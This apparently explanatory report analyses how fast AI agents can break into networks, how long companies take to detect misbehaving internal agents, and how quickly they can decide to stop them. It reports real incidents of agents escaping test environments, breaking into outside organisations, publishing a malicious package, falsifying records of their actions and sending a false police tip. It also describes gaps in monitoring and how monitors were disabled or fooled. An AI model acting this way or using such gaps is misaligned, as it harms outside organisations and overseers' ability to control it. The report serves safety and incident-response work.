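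In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

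AISI plots progress on this range against tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and allows up to 100 million of them per run. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Of the two cheaper models, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as even the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

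GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI put them four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. In July, AISI and its US counterpart assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses that assessment, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into weakly defended company networks unaided. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can't rely on the developer to notice misuse or withdraw the model, because the developer doesn't control that copy.

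AISI also estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of expert work. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A model with an eight-hour horizon may take one hour or twenty to complete a task that takes an expert eight. The horizon indicates how long a chain of steps an agent can complete before it fails, so it is a better guide to how far an agent could get than to how quickly.

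### Zero Energy: 15 hours on a hardened network

Times on AISI's hardest range so far are measured in hours. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, describes the range, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network in three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Each model started with network access but no login credentials for these systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research part.

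Three OpenAI models attempted it. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for the other two:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

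GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All of these figures work out to around $10 an hour, so the newer model seems to cost less mainly because it finishes sooner.

These are measurements of protection time, the P in Schwartau's rule, which McQueen and colleagues could only estimate. They vary a lot. If a company with this network needed ten hours to detect and stop an intruder, it would stop the median run in time but would be almost five hours too late for the fastest.

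Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to some press coverage that contrasted the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, because this compares building a test with passing it. The result does not show how long human attackers would need.

Several features of the test made the models' task easier. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulated company had automatic protection but no security team to respond to alerts. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly the access of an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and from inside it separately.

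The mistake makes the test more relevant to a company worried about its own agents, since an internal agent also starts inside. Such an agent would usually also have credentials, which the models in the test lacked. But the range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. A larger network has more routes through it but takes longer to explore. Thesis9 also reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a larger budget might well shorten the times.

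AISI has also tested a model that started with valid access. One frontier model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. At Zero Energy's rate of about $10 per hour, £150 would pay for most of a day of running the model, although prices differ between models.

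### Speed without defenders

An intruder who expects to be watched has to be careful, which takes time. The models in AISI's ranges faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so they had no reason to slow down. Their times therefore describe an agent that ignores the risk of detection or knows nobody is watching.

Such an agent would be conspicuous. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a March 2026 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems in several simulated networks, found that they left warning signals when they faced defences and had trouble with long chains of steps after the first break-in. Both assessments predate the Astra models, whose results on Zero Energy suggest that long chains are no longer much of an obstacle. It is harder to say whether newer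 models are also harder to detect, because a range without a security team can't test that.

In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Until somebody runs them, the published times cover only attacks that nobody was trying to stop.

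### Faster steps, no pauses and many copies

An AI agent can get through a network faster than a person because it may take less time on each step, it can work without stopping, and many copies of it can work at once.

Evidence about the time per step is the weakest. The Last Ones has an estimated human time but no published hours for the models, and Zero Energy has hours only for the models, so neither allows a direct comparison of humans and AI. The breakout statistics don't allow one either, because they mix intruders who used AI with those who did not.

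Part of the improvement in newer models probably comes from failing less often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on its multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt had the model's average chance of success and all attempts took equally long, an agent that kept trying would need an average of 3.7 attempts at the lower rate and 1.7 at the higher one. This would cut the expected time by more than half even if no step became faster.

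Working without pauses matters on long paths. Someone who works 40 hours a week is at work less than a quarter of the time, so an agent that took just as long over each step but never stopped would finish in less than a quarter of the time. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is less than two days for an agent and over a week for a person who works office hours. The Zero Energy times include this advantage but don't separate it from the others. There is almost no advantage on short paths, because a criminal who needs 29 minutes to reach a second machine can do it without a break.

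In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude had to wait for a person's approval before each major transition. An internal agent with standing permission would not have to wait, so a company that removes approval steps also removes delays that would slow any misuse.

The best-documented advantage in the espionage campaign was parallel work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations with little human effort. This let it attack more organisations in the same time, but did not make any single intrusion faster.

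Copies can also speed up an attack on a single target if their times vary. If all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had started at once against the same network, the fastest would have reached the goal after 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. An attacker who needed only one success could then have stopped the other 11, keeping the total cost to around $600. Copies also make at least one success more likely. At Mythos Preview's original success rate of three in ten on The Last Ones, five independent copies would have had an 83% chance of at least one success.

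The calculation assumes that the copies don't help or hinder one another, as in the tests, where each run was separate. In a real network, one copy could pass a credential to the rest and save them hours. It could also set off an alert that leads the defenders to all of them. Copies also can't divide up a chain of steps when each step depends on the result of the previous one, so even with thousands of agents, an attack takes at least as long as the fastest possible run through that chain.

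## How long it takes to notice a misbehaving agent

Intruders can cross a company's network in hours or even minutes, but the company often needs days or weeks to notice them. Security firms measure this delay as dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before somebody discovers them. Of the measures with long records, dwell time is the closest to detection time. It can be longer than detection time, which ends with the first alert, because staff may not realise what that alert means.

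### Dwell time in ordinary intrusions

Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigates computer break-ins for the victims. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, known as the dwell time, in the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated during 2025. That was three days longer than in 2024, but far shorter than the 146 days given for 2015 in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the findings.

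Fourteen days is about 700 times the 29 minutes that the average criminal in CrowdStrike's data took to reach a second machine. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from companies with different customers and cases. But even if either figure were far off, most intruders would still have plenty of time to reach a second machine.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders alerted them in 34% of cases, and the intruders did so in 14%. Ransomware groups usually have to announce themselves to get paid, and they were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Dwell time in those cases depends on how long the criminals took to finish, and very little on how alert the defenders were. More ransomware could therefore shorten the median dwell time even if defenders got no better at noticing intruders.

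The median time from intrusion to detection was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders reported it. A company can't count on outsiders to report its own misbehaving agents, because they would see no sign of an agent that misuses only internal systems.

The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases last. Half of the intrusions took at least 14 days to discover, and the median would be the same whether those took three weeks or three years. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and then use the access their employers give them. These workers may be the closest human parallel to a misbehaving internal agent, since both start with valid accounts and real work to do.

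Intrusions that used a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post on the same data, that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. By the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer work out how it got in.

As with worms, containment depends on the mean detection time rather than the median. If a company found 90 intrusions after ten days each and another ten after 393 days each, the median would be ten days and the mean about 48.

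### How companies watch their agents

A misbehaving agent should be easier to watch than a human intruder. The software that runs an agent can record everything the agent reads, every command it sends and every result it gets back. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the company can record that too. A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads these records and flags anything suspicious.

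Monitors catch much more misbehaviour when they can read the agent's reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by METR in which monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average without the reasoning and 80% with it. An action such as reading a configuration file can look harmless until the reasoning shows what the agent plans to do with the file.

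Some monitors check each action before the agent can carry it out. When they catch a harmful action, detection takes almost no time and the action does no harm. But every action has to wait for the check, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work. Other monitors review transcripts afterwards, perhaps minutes or days later. They don't slow the agent down, but the agent may have already done damage by the time they detect it.

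Running the most capable monitors on all agent activity is expensive, so developers often use cheaper monitors for most of it and save the strong ones for activity they consider risky. If the sorting rule classifies a dangerous session as low-risk, that session goes to a weak monitor or to none.

Conventional security tools also monitor the network, logins and files, and they work even if nobody reads the agent's transcript. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off an ordinary security alert and did no damage. Such tools are less useful against an agent that misuses its authorized access, because its logins look normal.

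False alarms limit how sensitive any of these systems can be. If a company ran 30,000 agents, as Anthropic did in August 2026, and its monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them each day, staff would have 300 false alarms a day to check. People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic had a similar problem with automated checks of its training environments (the tasks on which a model practises). According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

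Companies use further filters to reduce the number of flags that people have to read. A filter can discard a correct flag, so that nobody in the company learns of misbehaviour the monitor detected. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its monitoring, in which software summarises flagged cases and people review them. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they now miss more misbehaviour.

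### Coverage and delay at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the agents its staff use for coding. At the time, the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything an agent had seen and done, including the agent's reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The more serious cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes.

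The monitor had flagged agents that worked around restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any sabotage or scheming. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, and some they had not. This is encouraging but not a very demanding test, because cases that both the employees and the monitor missed would not show up in it.

The remaining 0.1% of the traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would have a reason to look for such a setup, so these setups could account for more than 0.1% of the serious misbehaviour.

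The 99.9% figure also applied only to coding. Charnock and colleagues note that the July 2026 incident arose in cybersecurity tests that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. They also ask whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code agents change. They used hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to analyse a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents.

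Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on what the agent is doing. That is slightly longer than criminals' average breakout time, but the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took over five hours. An alert after 30 minutes would have left a company more than four and a half hours to decide what to do and cut the agent off.

A simple calculation suggests that gaps in coverage can matter more than the delay. Suppose that misbehaviour comes to light after 30 minutes in the monitored 99.9% of traffic and after 90 days in the rest, and is equally common in both. The mean detection time is then

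0.999 × 0.5 hours + 0.001 × 2,160 hours ≈ 2.7 hours

and the unmonitored 0.1% accounts for about four fifths of it. Cutting the monitor's delay to 15 minutes would reduce the mean by only a quarter of an hour.

Missed cases have an even larger effect. If the monitor covers everything but catches only 80% of misbehaviour, and the rest is noticed after 90 days, the mean time to notice is 18 days. This is probably too pessimistic for an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, because the monitor gets several chances to catch it. Still, a company with similar figures would gain far more from catching more cases than from catching the same cases sooner.

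### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the broadest outside assessment so far of how companies monitor their own agents. It covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

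METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and whether they could keep it going once the company tried to stop it.

To assess what the agents were able to do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. According to METR's summary, they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

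METR drew its evidence on motive largely from real cases and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some where they broke out of test environments, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. Most of this behavior looks like overreach to complete a task.

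METR assessed whether agents had the opportunity to misbehave mainly by looking at the companies' monitoring. It found that the monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Published tests generally find that monitors miss some misbehaviour.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the monitors from the inside by acting as a misbehaving agent. Charnock and colleagues report that the researcher found two gaps. The monitoring did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it missed the work of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts.

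The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but the company was not monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If it had been, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An agent has to do most of its planning in a chain of thought that monitors can read, so METR judged that the same attempt would be very hard for the models of the time.

METR thought agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply only once the company suspects something, so they don't show how long a small deployment could run before anyone looked for it.

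A company might also notice a rogue deployment from the computing power it uses. METR found that the four companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked the use of computing power.

The terms of the project may have softened the findings somewhat. A company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, as long as it did so before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also have such information removed or anonymized. METR acknowledged that it wanted to keep good working relationships and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whose monitoring was weakest. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

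METR expected its conclusion to go out of date quickly, as rogue deployments became substantially more robust within months. Some of its evidence has already weakened. In March, one of the agents' limitations was that they were poor at hiding their actions. But in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. When METR and Redwood Research examined that incident, they found techniques for falsifying the record of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and a monitor that reads a falsified record can't be expected to notice what the agent did.

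The judgement that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown has held up better. Anthropic's incidents, which came to light over the same summer, don't contradict it, because each involved a single copy of a model that stuck to its assigned task and didn't try to hide evidence.

### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

Anthropic started searching its old test runs on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model doing a hacking exercise had reached the real internet because of a configuration mistake and broken into an outside organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months. Anthropic was able to reach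 two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The first search missed an earlier case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of test runs with internet access. One of them, from January, contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic (2026), the case was missed because the AI agent used in the first search did not find all the relevant transcripts.

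Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have many undiscovered cases, although Claude would not have reviewed any that the first scan missed.

The runs in the four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alert after 30 minutes would have left more than nine hours to stop even the shortest. But the agents had finished months before anyone knew about them, so it made no difference how fast Anthropic could have decided to stop them or cut them off.

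Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has acknowledged that its work on monitoring internal agents had overlooked tests, especially those run in other companies' environments. Sampling works reasonably well for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it can easily miss a rare one. If a company reviews 5% of its runs, a single bad run has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

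In one of the incidents, an outside security system reacted much sooner. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had installed it, including one that belonged to a security company whose systems Claude then entered. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its transcripts.

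Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably. New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have caught the other main incidents but not the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. These results may overstate how well the monitors would catch new incidents, because it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

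Another disclosure, on October 9, concerned an incident on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted the tip form, claiming it might have information about a case. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

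Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the same period as the time Anthropic took to report the incident. These accounts don't separate how long Anthropic took to notice the tip from how long it then waited to tell the police, so 81 days is only an upper limit on the detection time.

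| Incident | Date | Noticed | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | about 3 to 4 months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | by October 7, 2026 | up to 81 days |

These times are much longer than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but they are not typical of misbehaving agents, because Anthropic found the break-ins by searching old transcripts, which turns up only what nobody noticed at the time. Cases that a monitor catches quickly, such as the OpenAI run flagged within 15 minutes, attract less attention. Judging from the published cases, detection takes minutes when a working monitor covers the agent and months when none does, with few examples in between.

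The public depends on companies to disclose these incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Since July, Anthropic has added a program that monitors its tests in real time for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models. In October it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like that in the latest cases.

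### Why monitoring is getting harder

METR's relatively favourable view of monitoring in March depended on its assessment that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. An agent with a complicated plan would have had to write the plan where a monitor could read it.

Newer models depend less on written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite joint work by OpenAI and AISI, which found that OpenAI's Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought. It was also better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. OpenAI separately found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. The finding does not show that Astra does this unprompted.

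Training can also make the reasoning less trustworthy. If a model earns rewards for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out what looks bad. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but it found that a technical error had let the content of the model's reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. In April it paused all changes to its main training environments for about a month, partly to fix such problems. It has also added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

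If the agents' reasoning became useless to monitors, METR's averages suggest that monitors would miss 48% of misbehaviour instead of 20%. In the earlier example, where missed cases were discovered after 90 days, the mean detection time would rise from 18 days to 43.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse. It covers checks before a model's release, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. All three can get worse together, because investigators often rely on the same transcripts and reasoning as monitors. A company that missed an incident at the time might therefore also miss it in a later search like Anthropic's.

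Network and login alerts don't depend on a model's reasoning, so they should become more important if that reasoning becomes less informative. The alerts must cover the right systems, and outsiders can seldom check whether they do. Charnock and colleagues therefore want independent assessors to work inside AI companies continuously, because monitoring changes too often for occasional visits to be enough. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessors. In one test that Charnock and colleagues propose, capable models would try to escape from the environments a company really uses, and the time each successful escape goes undetected would be measured.

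## How long it takes to decide to stop an agent

An agent can keep running for hours even when an alert comes quickly, as happened in the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues used as an illustration. Responders have to work out what the alert means and find someone with the authority to stop the agent, and that person has to judge whether stopping it is worth the disruption.

### Fault, test or misconduct

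Triage is the first look at an alert, when a security team judges how serious it is and what probably caused it. An agent's odd behaviour can have an ordinary cause, such as a broken tool or a vague instruction, or it can be part of a test. Agents in hacking tests are told to scan networks and break into machines, so staff may take an alert about a scan as just a sign that the test is running. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to such a test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

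At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon proposed sorting AI incidents into attacks on the AI system, such as prompt injection or model theft, and harm from misuse or malfunction, including specification gaming (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST, where both work, planned separate guidance for each category.

Distinguishing an attack from a malfunction helps the investigation but can delay the decision to stop an agent. Suppose an agent starts copying confidential files. At first, responders can't tell whether an outsider planted an instruction to do this or the agent began without one. If the security team handles attacks and the research team handles malfunctions, the two may spend the first half hour deciding whose case it is. Either team would want the agent stopped, so they can decide that afterward.

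Under a newer definition, too, responders have to find the cause of an event before they can tell whether it qualifies. In October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) defined a *control incident* in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.) In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a hijacked agent does not count.

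In other ways the definition supports early action. It includes misbehaviour that affects nobody outside the company, and the agencies also define a near-miss, an event with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. In its press release on the practices, NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that waited for real-world impacts would often decide too late, because an agent looking for a way out of its test environment has not yet had any.

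### Finding someone who can decide

The engineer who understands an alert may not have the authority to halt an expensive training run or a service that customers use. Companies deal with this by escalating the decision, or passing it up a chain of command. Course slides on incident response at samsclass.info recommend clear thresholds for raising an alert's severity, a documented and rehearsed chain of command, and contact details for reaching key people at any hour. They also recommend a time limit at each level, after which an unanswered alert moves up automatically.

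If each person has ten minutes to answer and the first two don't, the third hears of the problem after 20 minutes and may not reply until minute 30. By then, the average criminal in CrowdStrike's data has reached a second machine.

Delays are far longer when nobody is on duty at night and at weekends. If an alert comes in at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay is 63 hours. Both Astra models typically needed less time than that to take over AISI's hardened practice network.

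Another recommendation in the slides is to have a separate communication channel in case the usual systems are compromised. This matters more with an internal agent than with most intruders, because the agent may have legitimate access to the company's chat and email. If responders use those systems to discuss whether to shut it down, the agent might read the discussion before they decide.

Involving executives can also slow the decision. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October practices call for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to make those decisions only after hearing the relevant risks. A restart can wait for a briefing because a paused agent does no further harm, but a pause often can't wait. A company could therefore let on-call staff pause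 an agent without approval and require an executive's decision only for the restart.

### What a stop costs

Pausing an agent has a cost even if the alert is false, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of a genuine problem, multiplied by the damage the pause would prevent, exceeds that cost. Suppose a pause would prevent $1 million in damage. If it costs $5,000 in lost work, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. If it takes down a service and costs $200,000, the threshold is 20%.

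Responders seldom know any of these numbers well. They do know that stopping an agent will disrupt work immediately and that colleagues will notice, whereas the damage from letting it run may never happen. The researchers who run an experiment are often the best people to explain what an agent is doing, but they also lose the most if it stops. It is therefore sensible to ask them for an explanation, but riskier to let them alone decide whether to stop it.

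The disruption from a shutdown also depends on how precisely the company can target it. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a company may fail to grasp how far an AI incident extends, and that this could lead it to suspend whole systems unnecessarily. A team can stop a single agent if it knows which one misbehaved and what it touched. Otherwise, it has to choose between stopping everything and delaying the decision while it investigates.

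### The ten practices of October 2026

Researchers proposed emergency plans before the incidents of 2026. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) argued that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risk from AI systems that human oversight fails to constrain. The three agencies published their practices after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into real organisations' systems.

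The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that merely use such agents may apply them as well. They follow the usual order of incident management:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
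| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Much of what would shorten a decision is preparation, the first practice that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. As part of it, they advise companies to write a control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, and to build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. A company that has already decided to end any test in which an agent reaches the open internet doesn't have to debate what to do when one does. Responders only have to confirm that the agent got there, and software may be able to do that for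 them.

The agencies also want mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent after an incident or a near-miss. They don't set a time limit, which leaves room for very different companies but also means that an auditor can't fail a company for being slow.

Another recommendation is to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any limits on it. These instructions guide responders as well as the agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, its instructions did not mention submitting forms, so anyone watching would have had to work out whether the action was forbidden. A rule against submitting forms would have made that clear immediately.

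If a company runs agents on single-use infrastructure, meaning machines it sets up for one task and then discards, responders can shut down a suspicious agent's machine without interrupting anyone else's work. A stop is then worthwhile at a lower probability of trouble. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, along with limits on communication between agents, to prevent agents from coordinating without permission.

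The second practice is for companies to set indicators and criteria for control incidents and near-misses, and to score their severity. Scores save time if each one comes with a response, such as "wake the head of security" or "pause now and ask later". But the agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so companies must devise their own for now. Two companies could score the same event differently, and one of them might let the agent keep running.

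The second practice also includes drills and simulations, which let a company measure its decision time before a real incident. A drill at three in the morning is probably more informative than one during working hours. The measured time is still likely to be too short, because people tend to decide faster when they know they are in a drill and won't have to explain a halted training run afterwards.

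Finally, the agencies recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. An outsider's warning starts the process of deciding whether to stop an agent, just as an internal alert does, but only once it reaches someone who understands it. A message to a general support address may take days to reach that person.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the May workshop, announced that the agency would update its general guidelines for responding to cyber security incidents. It also listed unfinished work, including how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users. Unclear responsibility can delay the decision to stop an agent that runs on another company's model. The company may wait for the developer to say whether the behaviour is normal, while the developer assumes that the company has already paused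 the agent.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI set out to centralise and strengthen its incident response. Its rules include deadlines in minutes:

- The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes.
- The gravest alerts page someone around the clock.
- If responders cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they pause the activity.
- OpenAI plans to have software terminate the activity automatically if nobody answers.

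Under the third rule, responders who are unsure about an agent stop it unless someone has shown that it is safe, rather than letting it run until someone shows that it is dangerous. Zou and colleagues' quarantine for computers works on the same principle.

In Pistillo and colleagues' example, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began the review. The rule would have required a decision two hours sooner, unless the reviewer had cleared the agent by then. How much sooner the agent would have stopped depends on how long it took to kill the run after the decision.

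If notification and assessment each take the full 30 minutes, one after the other, an hour passes before the pause. That is fast enough for an intrusion like those on AISI's hardened network, but too slow to keep an average criminal from reaching a second machine. If something spread at Code Red's rate, the number of infected machines would grow about sixfold in that hour.

The deadline for ruling out a real problem helps when responders are unsure, but not when they are confident and wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff reached the wrong conclusion in June, and a deadline might not have changed it. A deadline could even make such mistakes more likely, because a responder with five minutes left and an expensive run at stake has a reason to accept the first harmless explanation. To reduce this risk, companies could require evidence for clearing an agent, such as a note of which instruction permitted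 the action, or have someone outside the project confirm the decision.

Automatic termination stops the agent if nobody answers the page before a timer runs out. This puts an upper limit on decision time, which otherwise has none. The limit holds only if the alert goes off and the agent can't use its credentials to answer the page or switch off the timer.

### The case for automatic stopping

Industry has long let machines trigger some emergency stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. Engineers there can usually define a hazardous condition as a measurement past a limit, such as excessive pressure. Some agent behaviour is just as easy to define, such as connecting to a forbidden network, but whether an agent is hiding its intentions is a matter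 of judgement rather than measurement.

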